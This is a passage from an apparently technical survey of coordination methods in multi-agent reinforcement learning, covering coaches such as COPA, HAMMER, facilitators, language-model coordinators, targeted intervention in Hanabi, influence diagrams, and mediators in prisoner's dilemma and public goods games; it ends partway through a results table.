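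The 93% gain is also hard to interpret, because a worker's utility in that experiment fell when the language model playing the worker judged that the taxes didn't suit its persona. An entrepreneur who disliked high taxes, for example, could lose utility beyond the effect of the lost income. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from tax schedules that suited the personas better.

In another experiment, the workers elected a planner each year to set the taxes. In a group of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility than the other two. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose sharply under some planners and drifted under others.

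## Coordinators trained together with the team

In *The AI Economist*, the planner learned alongside the agents it taxed, but its reward was different from theirs. A coordinator can also learn from the same team reward as its agents. An agent then has no separate interest that would make it reject good advice, but it still has to learn what the advice means. The messages are numbers with no meaning at first, and the coordinator learns what to send while the agents learn how to respond.

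### A coach and its players

*Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces COPA, a method for teams whose members change. Suppose a job needs one agent, the reward depends on that agent's skill, and the team loses reward if several agents turn up. A fixed team can learn by trial and error who should go. When members change, an agent that knows only its own skill can't tell whether it is the best one for the job. Agents could pass on news of each arrival, but it might take several steps to reach everyone, whereas a coach that sees the whole team can tell every agent at the same time.

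COPA repeats three steps.

1. Every *T* steps, the coach observes the full state of the environment, including each player's characteristics, such as speed and skill.
2. The coach's neural network produces a separate strategy vector for each player. This is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning.
3. For the next *T* steps, each player chooses its own actions based on what it has observed and its latest strategy vector.

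The coach and players train together using Q-learning. Each player estimates the value of its possible actions, and a mixing network combines these estimates into one for the team. When a player's estimate rises, the team's estimate never falls, so each player can choose the action it rates highest without lowering the team's estimate. Training corrects the estimates using the team reward. The corrections pass back through the players' networks into the coach's, so the coach learns which vectors lead to better play.

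The players could still learn to ignore the coach. To prevent this, COPA adds a training term that, like the one in Signal Instructed Coordination, favours behaviour that reveals which vector a player received. COPA infers the vector from everything the player observes and does until it receives the next one. The term also keeps the vectors varied.

### When the coach stays silent

Sending messages can be costly, for example when the players are battery-powered drones. The coach therefore works out a new vector every *T* steps but sends it only if it is far enough from the player's current one:

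$$\lVert z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}} \rVert_2 \ge \beta$$

If a player's vector is (1, 2) and the new one is (1.3, 2.4), the distance is 0.5, so a coach with a threshold β of 2 sends nothing. The designer can change β after training, so the same team can run with more or fewer messages.

Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that the team's expected return is at most 2(*n*ηβ + κ)/(1 − γ) below the optimum. Here *n* is the number of players, η is how sharply the estimated return changes with a strategy vector, κ is the error in the estimates, and γ is the discount factor, which sets the weight of future rewards. With four players and γ = 0.99, the bound is 800ηβ + 200κ, so it is informative only if the estimates are very accurate and depend little on the exact vector.

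The main experiment was a game in which players collect resources of three colours, carry them home one at a time, and catch an invader that sometimes appears. Players differ in speed and in how well they collect each colour, and they can see only a ninth of the map's width in any direction. They trained in teams of two to four. The tests used teams of five or six, and teams that gained or lost a player every 8 to 12 steps. The tests also gave players skill levels that had not come up in training.

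| Method | Steps with a message or full view | Reward, five players | Reward, six players | Reward, changing team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | – | 115 | 142 | 72 |
| No coach | 0% | 97 | 115 | 66 |
| No coach, full view every four steps | 25% | 93 | 104 | 69 |
| No coach, full view at every step | 100% | 157 | 180 | 114 |
| COPA, β = 0 | 25% | 176 | 203 | 125 |
| COPA, β = 3 | 13% | 169 | 195 | 120 |
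| COPA, β = 5 | 8% | 149 | 175 | 105 |
| COPA, β = 8 | 4% | 109 | 131 | 81 |

The players without a coach used A-QMIX, the method COPA builds on. COPA outperformed these players even when they could always see everything. Giving them a full view every four steps made little difference, so the coach seems to help by interpreting the information as well as supplying it. In a separate comparison of message intervals, COPA did best with a message every four steps and worse with one every two. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the coach helps most when it makes the players behave consistently over time.

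The paper's main result is that performance stays high when the coach sends only 13% of the messages it would send by messaging every player at every step. The four-step schedule alone reduces the rate to 25%. The silence rule then cuts about half of the remaining messages and lowers the reward by 4%. At a message rate of 4%, the reward falls by more than a third, and the five- and six-player teams do worse than the hand-written rule.

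In a second game, firefighting robots moved around a ten-by-ten grid of buildings. COPA outperformed the baselines even when its coach sent messages in only 15% of steps. Players without a coach did worse with a full view than with a limited one, and letting COPA's players see further also lowered their reward. The extra information may have made learning harder.

The results were weaker in StarCraft battles, where the team started in scattered groups. COPA won 26% of battles in one scenario and 12% in the other. REFIL, a method without a coach, won 13% and 6%, which rose to 22% and 9% when its units had a full view every four steps. At a 4% message rate, COPA won 14% of battles in the first scenario, barely more than REFIL without the extra views, though the paper describes this performance as strong.

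### One number at every step

*HAMMER* (Gupta, Srinivasaraghavan and colleagues, 2021) uses more frequent but much shorter messages. A central agent receives every local agent's observations and actions, and sends each agent a private message at every step. In the main task, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. The central agent receives their combined observations as 54 numbers, and each message it sends is a single number.

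The central agent helped only slightly when it learned by trial and error from the agents' reward. Gupta and colleagues point out that a useful message can go unrewarded because its recipient misreads it or another agent received a bad one. The agents learned much faster when training corrections passed directly from their network into the central agent's, as in COPA. In the standard version of the task, adding noise to the messages during training worked best. The noise pushed each message towards one of two extremes, which may have kept the central agent from including too much detail.

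Two comparisons suggest that the content of the messages mattered. Agents that received random numbers did slightly worse than agents with no messages, and agents that received all 54 numbers did far worse. The messages also helped agents that couldn't see one another. In that version, the central agent did better without the added noise, perhaps because the agents needed more detailed messages.

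HAMMER also worked when each agent had its own reward. Walking robots had to carry a long package together, and the central agent learned from the reward of whichever robot it was messaging. The robots did considerably better than independent learners. But their interests were closely aligned, since they all lost if the package fell. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how HAMMER would do with agents whose interests conflict.

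In both tasks, messages carried no penalty and always arrived. The local agents could ignore them, but agents that learn to use messages may come to depend on them. Gupta and colleagues don't report how trained agents performed once they stopped receiving messages.

### A penalty for relying on messages

In *Coordinating Policies Among Multiple Agents via an Intelligent Communication Channel*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022) try to limit this dependence during training. Their coordinator, called a facilitator, observes nothing itself. Each agent sends it a summary of its own observations, and the facilitator combines these summaries in a small memory that every agent can read. With 30 agents, this takes 60 messages per step, compared with 870 if every agent messaged every other.

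A facilitator with this much information could end up controlling the agents, so the method restricts its influence in two ways. The agents share a pool of three policies, and the facilitator's message can affect only which policy an agent uses. The policy then picks actions from the agent's own observations. The agents also pay a penalty for letting messages change their choice of policy. Training maximises:

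$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\, I(Z; M \mid S)$$

Here $r$ is the team's return, $Z$ is the agent's choice of policy, and λ sets the size of the penalty. $I$ is the mutual information between $Z$ and the message $M$, given $S$, what the agent already knows.

Liu, Shah and colleagues compare the agents to a herd of deer that normally graze but sometimes have to flee together, either north or east. If they have to flee north on 1% of days and east on another 1%, and each deer relies entirely on the facilitator to know when, the mutual information is only 0.16 bits per day. It would be about 1.6 bits if grazing, fleeing north and fleeing east were equally likely. The penalty is therefore small for agents that usually follow a default and rely on messages only in rare emergencies.

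COPA's training term does the opposite of the facilitator's penalty, rewarding players for behaviour that reveals which message they received. It is meant to keep players from ignoring useful messages, while the penalty is meant to keep agents from using messages for decisions they could make alone. Both methods also train on the team's reward, so agents with a facilitator still have reason to use a message that adds more to that reward than the penalty takes away.

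In a game where drones try to avoid ghosts, the facilitator improved results by about 45% over both direct messages and no communication. The policy pool added another 25%. The lead over the other methods grew as the number of drones increased from 2 to 30. The penalty helped the agents learn, and penalising the choice of policy worked better than penalising individual actions. But a facilitator was available throughout these tests, so they don't show whether the penalty produced agents that could manage without one.

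*Stateful active facilitator* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, removes the messages that agents use when acting. The facilitator sends information only to a central critic during training, and the agents choose among the policies using their own observations. They collected more treasure in grid games than agents trained with two standard methods. However, when each treasure required two agents instead of one, every method's performance fell by more than half, and with three required, no method learned anything useful. Because the agents receive no messages when acting, message loss can't affect them, but the facilitator also can't alert them to a new danger.

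### Acting well when messages fail

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a central design question is how much global information agents can rely on during execution. When all agents share a reward, autonomy means being able to act well on local knowledge when messages are late, rare or absent, and has little to do with agents pursuing their own interests.

COPA's results at different values of β are evidence of how infrequent messages affect reward, because they come from the same trained teams. But the players always had a strategy to follow, even if it was an old one, and the coach skipped the updates that changed their strategies least. A faulty network would also lose important updates, so reward could drop further.

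The same results give indirect evidence about late messages, because none of the experiments with COPA, HAMMER or the facilitator deliberately delayed them. At a message rate of 4%, players follow each strategy for about 25 steps on average. Reducing the rate hurt performance less when resources always appeared in the same places, and more when the team kept changing and invaders appeared.

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how agents perform when messages go missing. Their agents share observations with one another instead of using a coordinator. The researchers varied the probability that each observation arrived, from 0 to 1, across six tasks and four learning algorithms. Some agents trained with everyone's observations and then received zeros in place of any that went missing. In 15 of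 the 24 combinations of task and algorithm, these agents did worse on average than agents that had never communicated, although some of the differences were small.

In a food-gathering task with the QMIX algorithm, agents that never communicated scored 0.55, and agents trained on full information scored 0.25. Santos and colleagues raised the second score to 0.44 by giving the agents a model that predicts missing observations, and to 0.60 by also randomly removing observations during training. The agents needed practice at acting on predictions, which suggests that agents trained with a coordinator might also benefit from losing some of its messages during training.

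### Unfamiliar teammates

A coordinator may also have to work with agents that don't receive its messages. In *CORD*, Matsuyama, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this with a successor to COPA in which a controller sees every agent's observations and assigns roles. Besides the team's reward, the method rewards roles that respond to what the other agents are doing and roles that differ from one another. The table shows the average reward for five-player teams in the resource game. In the last column, the controller directed only one to four of the players, and the rest followed the game's built-in behaviour.

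| Version | All players directed | Some players not directed |
|---|---|---|
| Random roles | 118 | 110 |
| Controller trained on the team's reward alone | 176 | 93 |
| Full CORD | 183 | 139 |

With unfamiliar teammates, the controller trained on reward alone did worse than assigning roles at random. Its players had probably learned roles that worked only when everyone else had one too. COPA scored 130 in this test. CORD did better, but still lost about a quarter of its reward. CORD also had the best win rate in 8 of 12 StarCraft tests with new teams or teammates. Matsuyama and colleagues acknowledge that agents still need global information periodically, which they describe as a trade-off between generalising to new teams and decentralisation.

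A team's reward can rise because its agents coordinate or because each has become better at the task. To distinguish the two, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, replaced trained predators' partners with random ones or with partners from other training runs. They also checked whether a pair caught more prey than its members' separate contributions would predict. In a task where one predator could catch prey alone, predators that learned the values of joint actions coordinated no more than independent learners. Central learning's one benefit came from having both predators carry out the best joint action, which cut capture time by 42% in one setting on a small grid but didn't help on a larger one. Similar partner swaps could show how much of a coached team's success comes from coordination.

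### Language models as coordinators

Large language models can give instructions in ordinary words, but *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) notes that the largest are too slow and expensive for teams that act in real time. Before training, it instead uses a compact model to suggest which agents should take account of one another.

Other methods use language models during training. In *Language-Driven Coordination and Learning in Multi-Agent Simulation Environments* (2025), the model receives the global state and gives agents subgoals and hints, and the agents later act on their own. *CRAFT* (2025) trains robots with a language model that divides a task into stages and writes reward code for each stage. If the robots fail, a model that can process images suggests changes to the rewards.

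Siedler and Gemp (2025), in *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, let a language model intervene while three simulated firefighting planes fly. It converts instructions into targets and steers the planes towards them, overriding their learned policy for up to 300 steps. Siedler and Gemp estimate that each intervention typically affects about 200 of those steps, so the model is closer to a part-time controller than a coordinator.

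The planes averaged a reward of 238 without interventions. A fixed instruction to send planes to their closest fire raised this to 438 with one language model and 376 with another. When the models devised their own strategies, the averages were 372 and 331. The abstract says these strategies had a stronger impact than the fixed instruction, but the paper's results show the opposite. Both models were small, and a more capable one might plan better. The interventions continued throughout, so the results don't show how well the planes had learned to fight fires alone.

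Language models can also coordinate other language models, a setting where a delay of a few seconds matters less. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that divides up a task, writes instructions for larger models and controls which of them see one another's work. The team it directed outperformed each of the larger models working alone. The coordinator in *TRINITY* (2025), which can be less capable than the models it directs, chooses one model at a time to plan, work or check the answer, and stops when a checker accepts the answer or the turns run out.

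In both systems, only the coordinator learns, and the other models act only on its instructions. Those models are capable on their own, so if the coordinator failed, a user could still give the whole task to one of them and would lose only the benefit of teamwork.

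## Signalling every agent compared with guiding one

A coach like COPA's sends instructions to every player. Liu and colleagues, in their work on targeted intervention, ask whether a coordinator could guide only one agent and rely on the others to adapt to it. For example, self-driving cars merging onto a motorway may have no common channel for instructions. But if a coordinator can tell one car to slow down, the cars around it can respond to the gap it leaves.

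Liu and colleagues compared signalling every agent with guiding only one in the card game Hanabi. With two players, guiding one produced about the same scores as guiding both, and the single guided player often followed its instructions more closely. They also argue that either approach makes it easier for independent learners to reach an equilibrium, but this is true only if the guidance changes the agents' payoffs in a particular way.

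### Influence diagrams and relevance graphs

The argument relies on influence diagrams. Koller and Milch (2001) developed the multi-agent version in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* to show the structure of a game. The diagrams have decision nodes, utility nodes, and chance nodes, which represent things no agent chooses, such as the weather or a coordinator's signal. An agent can have several utility nodes, whose values add up to its total payoff.

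In Koller and Milch's example, Alice wants to build a patio with a view of the ocean, but her neighbour Bob's tree blocks it. She can poison the tree. Bob can't tell whether she has done so, but if the tree looks sick, he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice sees whether the doctor comes and then decides whether to build.

One decision relies on another if choosing the best strategy for the first requires knowing the strategy for the second. Alice's decision to poison the tree relies on Bob's strategy, because a doctor might save it. Bob's decision doesn't rely on Alice's strategy, because he can see whether the tree is sick, and in this example its chance of survival doesn't depend on what made it sick.

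A relevance graph shows all these dependencies, with a node for each decision and an arrow wherever one relies on another. The graph for Alice and Bob has no cycles, so the game can be solved one decision at a time. Bob's strategy comes first because it relies on nothing else. Alice's strategy for the patio comes next, and then her strategy for the poison.

Koller and Milch also give a test for finding the arrows. To check whether decision X relies on decision Y, they add an imaginary node with an arrow into Y, representing a change in Y's strategy. The graph needs an arrow between X and Y if this change could affect any part of the payoff that X also affects, given X and everything the agent knows when choosing it.

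### Why cycles are a problem for independent learners

In the stag hunt, A's best action depends on B's strategy, and B's depends on A's. The relevance graph therefore has a cycle, so neither decision can be solved first. If the agents learn independently, each one's environment keeps changing as the other learns. When the graph has no cycle, an agent that doesn't rely on any other can settle on a strategy, which gives the agents that rely on it a stable environment to learn in.

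When decisions form a cycle, Koller and Milch solve them together as one smaller game. They tested this on a game in which landowners along a new road each care about what their neighbours build. Only owners directly across the road from each other form a cycle, so the game splits into pairs. Their algorithm solved it for 34 owners in 81 minutes, although the full game has about 3 × 10^32 possible outcomes. Liu and colleagues compare this joint solution to centralised training, which also works out several agents' policies together.

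Independent learners can settle even when there is a cycle. In the harsh version of the stag hunt, policy-gradient learners usually settle, but on hare. Removing the cycle makes an equilibrium easier to reach, but doesn't guarantee a good one.

### Whether a signal to everyone removes the cycle

According to Liu and colleagues, the relevance graph for global intervention has no cycle. The stag hunt shows when this is true.

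Suppose both hunters hear a horn before they choose. A still can't see what B will do, and B's action still affects whether stag or hare gives A the higher payoff, so A's decision relies on B's even after A hears the horn. B's decision relies on A's in the same way, so the cycle remains. Private recommendations don't remove it either, because whether an agent should obey still depends on whether the others obey.

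A payment can remove the cycle. If the coordinator makes A the earlier promise of 12 for hunting stag alone, A's payoff becomes:

$$u_A = 1 + 1\,[\text{A hunts stag}] + 2\,[\text{B hunts stag}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. B's action still changes A's payoff, but stag is now better for A by exactly 1 whatever B does, so A no longer needs to know B's strategy to choose.

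| Guidance | Does A rely on B? | Does B rely on A? | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Horn that both hear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promise of 12 to A only | No | Yes | No |
| Promise of 12 to both | No | No | No |

By Koller and Milch's definition, two agents who choose simultaneously and see only a shared signal form a cycle unless the payoffs are separate in this sense for at least one of them. The arrows from the signal to the decisions don't remove the cycle, so the diagram of global intervention must assume such payoffs. Liu and colleagues also mention a case in which agents learn only from the central signal and the relevance graph has no arrows, which corresponds to the last row of the table.

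The exact payment affects the relevance graph more than it affects the hunters' choices. With a promise of 13, stag would still always be better for A, by 1 or 2 depending on B's action. The graph would then still have a cycle, although A wouldn't need to know B's strategy to choose. As Koller and Milch point out, the graph shows where one decision could depend on another given the game's structure, and particular payoffs can remove that dependence.

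The third row of the table shows the appeal of guiding one agent. The promise leads A to learn to hunt stag, and B then does better by hunting stag too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), although the coordinator offered B nothing. But the diagrams of targeted intervention have only two agents. If catching a stag took three hunters, B and C would still have to rely on each other after the coordinator guided A, and both could still end up hunting hare. One guided agent may also have too little influence in a large group, like a single follower of an advertised plan in a consensus game.

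### How pre-strategy intervention works

Liu and colleagues call their method for guiding one agent *pre-strategy intervention*. It adds a decision node, the pre-decision, with an arrow into the targeted agent's decision. A rule called the pre-policy takes the agent's information and the coordinator's signal as input, and its output influences what the agent does.

The coordinator has two aims: the team's task and an additional goal, such as following a particular convention. Their sum is the total utility, $U_{\text{tot}}$, and its best possible value is $u^*$. The method tries to maximise the causal effect of the guidance, which is how much it raises the chance of that value:

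$$\Delta = P(U_{\text{tot}} = u^* \mid \text{guidance}) - P(U_{\text{tot}} = u^* \mid \text{no guidance})$$

If two hunters reached the stag equilibrium 16% of the time on their own and 90% of the time when the coordinator guided A, the causal effect of the guidance would be 74 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues prove that some intervention doesn't lower this chance and that, under technical conditions, a best intervention exists. This is a weak guarantee, because an intervention that changes nothing satisfies the first part, and the best intervention could still have no effect. They also don't prove that training will find the best intervention, so the case for the method depends mainly on the experiments.

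In the experiments, a small neural network acts as the pre-policy.

1. At each step, the network receives the targeted agent's observation and the extra reward that the agent earned on the previous step for pursuing the additional goal.
2. It outputs a list of numbers, which the agent uses as an extra input when it estimates the value of its actions.
3. Training adjusts the pre-policy and the agent's own network together to maximise the task reward plus the extra reward.

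The guidance changes both the information the targeted agent receives and what it is rewarded for. Each agent has its own network, so training the targeted agent doesn't directly change the other agents' networks. In the global version, every agent has a pre-policy and pursues the additional goal.

### Three agents and three landmarks

The first test used the task from the HAMMER experiments, in which three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. The targeted agent earned an extra reward for staying close to a fixed landmark in one scenario, and for approaching whichever landmark was farthest from its teammates in the other. Liu and colleagues combined their method with three algorithms: independent Q-learning, QMIX and VDN, which trains agents centrally by adding up their value estimates. They ran every setting with five random seeds.

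A simple calculation shows why guiding one agent could help. If all three agents pick a landmark at random, they cover all three landmarks only 22% of the time. If one always goes to the first landmark and the other two choose randomly between the rest, the rate rises to 50%. The targeted agent helps by being predictable, even if its landmark is no better than the others. Liu and colleagues explain the fixed-landmark results the same way. Without guidance, the targeted agent showed no tendency to go to its assigned landmark, so going there wasn't necessary for the task, but doing so consistently helped the team coordinate.

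With guidance for one agent, independent Q-learners did about as well on the task as agents trained with VDN. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation of their analysis of relevance graphs, but it is better evidence that making one agent predictable helps than that guidance removed the cycle from the graph. All three agents share the task reward, and the best landmark for each depends on where the others go. The targeted agent's extra reward doesn't change this, and the two unguided agents still rely on each other, so the relevance graph for the actual task still has cycles.

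Liu and colleagues also tested a version without the pre-policy, in which the targeted agent received only the extra reward. This agent pursued the additional goal effectively and did better on the task than unguided teams, but worse than agents with the full method. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving one agent a well-chosen extra reward, while the pre-policy helps that agent balance the reward with the team's task.

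The comparison with unguided agents also depends on whether those agents share a network. In the scenario with the farthest landmark, the method clearly outperformed unguided agents with separate networks, but its results were only comparable to those of unguided agents that shared one. If a team's members can run copies of a single policy, sharing a network may provide much of the same benefit without guidance.

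### Teaching a convention in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game in which players can see one another's cards but not their own. They try to play each of five suits in order, from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player can give a hint about a teammate's cards, discard a card or play one. Each hint uses one token from a shared supply, and each discard restores one. Teams do better with conventions that give actions extra meaning, but every player has to understand those conventions the same way.

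Liu and colleagues guided one player in a two-player game towards one of two conventions.

- **5 Save.** Each suit has only one 5, so the player should warn its teammate about any 5 before the teammate discards it. If the teammate has a 5 that nobody has hinted at, the guided player loses 1 for giving a hint that doesn't help identify it.
- **The Chop.** The player should discard its newest card that nobody has hinted at. It loses 2 for discarding a different card, and 1 for discarding when it has received hints about all its cards.

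The researchers used two algorithms in which agents learn independently (IPPO and PQN-IQL) and two with centralised training (MAPPO and PQN-VDN). With 5 Save, guiding one player improved both scores and adherence to the convention. Independent learners with guidance matched or outperformed centrally trained teams without it. With The Chop, the gains over players with separate networks were generally large, but smaller with IPPO.

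#### Whether the partner learned the convention

Liu and colleagues treat the convention as a desired Nash equilibrium and interpret the guided player's high extra reward as strong evidence that the team reached it, but the reward is limited evidence. Under 5 Save, a player that never gives a hint loses nothing, so it could get the highest possible reward without ever saving a 5. The higher game scores make this unlikely, but the reward alone doesn't rule it out. The reward also measures only the guided player's behaviour, not whether its partner understood or adopted the convention. Showing that the players had reached an equilibrium would require checking that neither could do better by changing its own strategy.

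Hanabi is also a difficult case for the theory. Koller and Milch describe a card game in which one player sees a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet. The second player needs to know the first one's strategy to work out what the bet reveals. Similarly, a Hanabi player can learn as much as possible from a hint only if it knows how its partner chooses hints, and the partner needs to know how the player will respond. Guiding one player doesn't remove this dependence, though it may give the partner a more consistent pattern to learn from.

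#### Noisy observations

Another test with The Chop added noise to the players' estimates of which cards they might hold. When the noise was present in both training and testing, the guided team still generally did better than unguided teams, and the targeted player followed the convention. When the noise was present only in training, the team kept its advantage in the game, but the targeted player followed the convention no better than an unguided player with a separate network. The targeted player also had no significant advantage in following the convention when the noise was present only in testing. The guidance seems to depend on training the agents in the same conditions in which they will be used.

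### Guiding one player or all of them

The targeted and global versions of pre-strategy intervention offer the most direct comparison, because both use the same method to promote the same convention. In the main Hanabi setting, the two versions had broadly similar scores across the algorithms. But the targeted player typically followed the convention more closely than the average player did when the coordinator guided everyone. Liu and colleagues point to three plots that show this difference clearly.

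The average number of violations per guided player doesn't show which team followed the convention more overall. Suppose that under targeted guidance, the guided player breaks the convention once per game and its unguided partner breaks it four times, while under global guidance each player breaks it twice. Targeted guidance then has the lower average per guided player, one violation instead of two, even though that team commits five violations in total and the globally guided team commits four. A coordinator that wants everyone to follow the convention would need to know the total.

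In four-player Hanabi, the targeted version also scored significantly higher than the global version. This is the strongest evidence against guiding everyone, since it concerns the team's main task and a larger group. But Liu and colleagues ran this comparison with only one algorithm, PQN-VDN.

They suggest that guiding every player towards the same convention can lead to redundant or conflicting actions. This is plausible in Hanabi because the players share a supply of hint tokens. If everyone prioritises hints about 5s, the team may run out of tokens for other hints. The experiments don't test this explanation separately, for example by giving the players different conventions or limiting how many act on the convention at once.

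The explanation also applies only to some kinds of global guidance, which may fail when it gives all agents the same goal but still work well when it divides the task among them. In the landmark task, rewarding all three agents for approaching the same landmark would cause conflict, but a coordinator could assign each agent a different one. If they all reached their landmarks, the team would cover every landmark every time, instead of 50% of the time as in the calculation with one predictable agent. COPA learned to send different instructions to different players, and its teams outperformed uncoached ones.

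#### Two other global methods

Liu and colleagues also compared their targeted method with LIIR and LAIES, which both give extra rewards to all agents. They had modified both for the tests.

LIIR learns an extra reward function for each agent, which *DCIR* (2023) describes as a way to encourage more varied behaviour. LIIR uses these rewards alongside the team's reward when training the agents with a critic. LAIES addresses "lazy" agents, which contribute little when the environment rarely rewards the team. According to *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), individual rewards of this kind are particularly useful when team rewards are rare.

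The targeted method consistently did better than these methods on the main task, in both the landmark game and Hanabi. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of learning to give several agents useful goals that don't conflict. But the targeted method also had an additional goal designed by the researchers, such as a convention that human players already use, which LIIR and LAIES lacked. The gap could therefore come from knowing a good convention rather than from guiding one agent instead of all of them.

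The global version of pre-strategy intervention avoids this problem, but it extends a method designed for one agent. A method designed from the start to guide a whole group might do better, especially if it coordinated the instructions. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison or added such a method to it.

### Which agent to guide

A coordinator that guides one agent has to decide which one. In the experiments, the researchers chose the agent in advance and kept it fixed. They leave criteria for this choice to future work and suggest that measuring how much an agent can influence its environment might help.

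Liu and colleagues tested how the choice of which agent to guide affected performance in a version of the landmark task where one agent moved five times as fast as the other two. Guiding one of the slower agents led to slightly better team performance than guiding the fast one. They think the main difficulty was coordination between the two slower agents, which remained when the fast one received the guidance. The result suggests that the most capable agent is not always the best one to guide. It fits the example of the three hunters, where guiding A doesn't determine what B and C should do.

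The experiments don't show how much targeted guidance lowers the payoff of the agent that receives it, because all the agents share the task reward. When agents have their own payoffs, the targeted agent can bear most of the losses involved in changing the group. In the stag hunt, if the coordinator persuades A to hunt stag without paying it, A gets −10 per round until B joins in, while B gets 3 from hare. Persuading both hunters to switch at once would avoid this loss, but each would have to trust the other to follow. With the promise of 12, the coordinator bears the loss instead. If it makes the offer only to A, it pays until B has learned to respond. Extending the offer to B may shorten the transition, because B then has a direct reason to switch too.

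## Coordinators that agents may refuse

A coordinator that pays or advises agents leaves the choice of action with them, whereas a mediator acts for the agents that let it. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable party that can ask agents for the right to play on their behalf and that behaves in a way fixed in advance. It can't stop anyone from playing the game directly. In traffic, for example, a navigation service might choose routes for the cars that hand over the decision, while other drivers choose their own.

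The mediators in this section have a public plan, and how they act for an agent depends on which other agents have delegated to them. This lets them sustain cooperation in games where no recommendation could.

### Delegating in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. An agent always gets 1 more by defecting, so self-interested agents both defect.

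Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. Each agent can now cooperate, defect, or delegate.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

A never gets less by delegating than by defecting. If B acts alone, the mediator defects for A, so A gets the same as if it had defected itself. If B delegates too, A gets 2 instead of 1. A therefore doesn't need to be confident that B will delegate. If B delegates with probability *q*, A gains *q* on average by delegating rather than defecting. In the harsh stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter had to be more than 11/12 sure that its partner would hunt stag too. Once both agents delegate, neither can gain by leaving alone,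 and they can't both gain by leaving together.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner always defects gets a payoff of 1 whether it delegates or not. Learners discover the benefit of delegating only if they sometimes delegate in the same round.

The condition in the mediator's plan is essential. If the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, a lone delegator facing a defector would get 0, and an agent whose partner delegated would get 3 by defecting. But protecting lone delegators can have a drawback in other settings. In the simulated marketplace of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), traders vote on a mediator and then decide whether to delegate each trade. They are told that cancelling a trade when only one side has delegated prevents exploitation but may discourage use of the mediator.

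Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show in *Routing Mediators* that a natural class of mediators can also make fair and efficient outcomes stable against groups of agents that deviate together.

### Training a mediator alongside the agents

The right plan is easy to write down for the prisoner's dilemma, but larger games may need a mediator that learns. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) trains one together with the agents it serves. Each agent learns only from its own rewards and has one extra action, delegating to the mediator for the next *k* steps. The mediator sees who has delegated and what those agents observe, and chooses an action for each of them.

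The simplest version of the mediator, which Ivanov and colleagues call naive, maximises the total reward of the agents that delegate to it. This is enough to produce cooperation in a two-agent prisoner's dilemma. Both agents learned to delegate about 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate almost only when both had delegated.

With three agents, one can benefit from the others' cooperation without joining them. Suppose each agent can contribute one unit to a common fund, which doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each gains 1. If only two do, each contributor gains 1/3 and the third agent gains 4/3. A naive mediator contributes for the agents that delegate to it whenever there are at least two, so the third agent does better by staying out, and the group's total gain is 2 instead of 3.

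The mediator can prevent this by contributing only three quarters of the time when just two agents have delegated. The third agent then expects to gain 1 whether it joins or stays out. If it stays out, the two delegating agents do worse under this rule, gaining only 1/4 each.

#### Two participation constraints

Ivanov and colleagues train the mediator to find such plans by adding two constraints. If $V_i(C)$ is agent *i*'s expected return when the set of agents $C$ delegates, the constraints are:

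$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V_i(C)\bigr] \ge \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_i(C \setminus \{i\})\bigr] \quad \text{when } i \text{ is in } C$$

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V_i(C \cup \{i\})\bigr] \ge \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_i(C)\bigr] \quad \text{when } i \text{ is not in } C$$

Under the first condition, an agent that delegates should do at least as well as it would by leaving. Under the second, an agent that stays out should do no better than it would by joining. Both conditions use averages over the groups that might form, because agents decide before they know who else will delegate. Training estimates these averages with a central critic that learns every agent's return, whether or not the agent delegates.

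When the mediator picks an action for agent *i*, it then learns from an adjusted reward:

$$\sum_{j \in C} r_j \;+\; \lambda_i r_i \;-\; \sum_{j \notin C} \lambda_j r_j$$

The weights λ rise while a constraint is violated and fall when it is met with a margin. The mediator therefore gives extra weight to an agent that would rather leave, and learns to withhold benefits from agents that would rather stay out. A plan that meets both constraints always exists, since the mediator could copy what each agent would have done alone.

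#### Results in the public goods games

The table shows the average reward in the common-fund games, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. In the ten-round games, agents could in each round contribute half of what they had, so early contributions made later ones larger.

| Game | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, 3 agents | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
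| One round, 10 agents | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| One round, 25 agents | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Ten rounds, 3 agents, delegate round by round | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Ten rounds, 3 agents, delegate once for all ten | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
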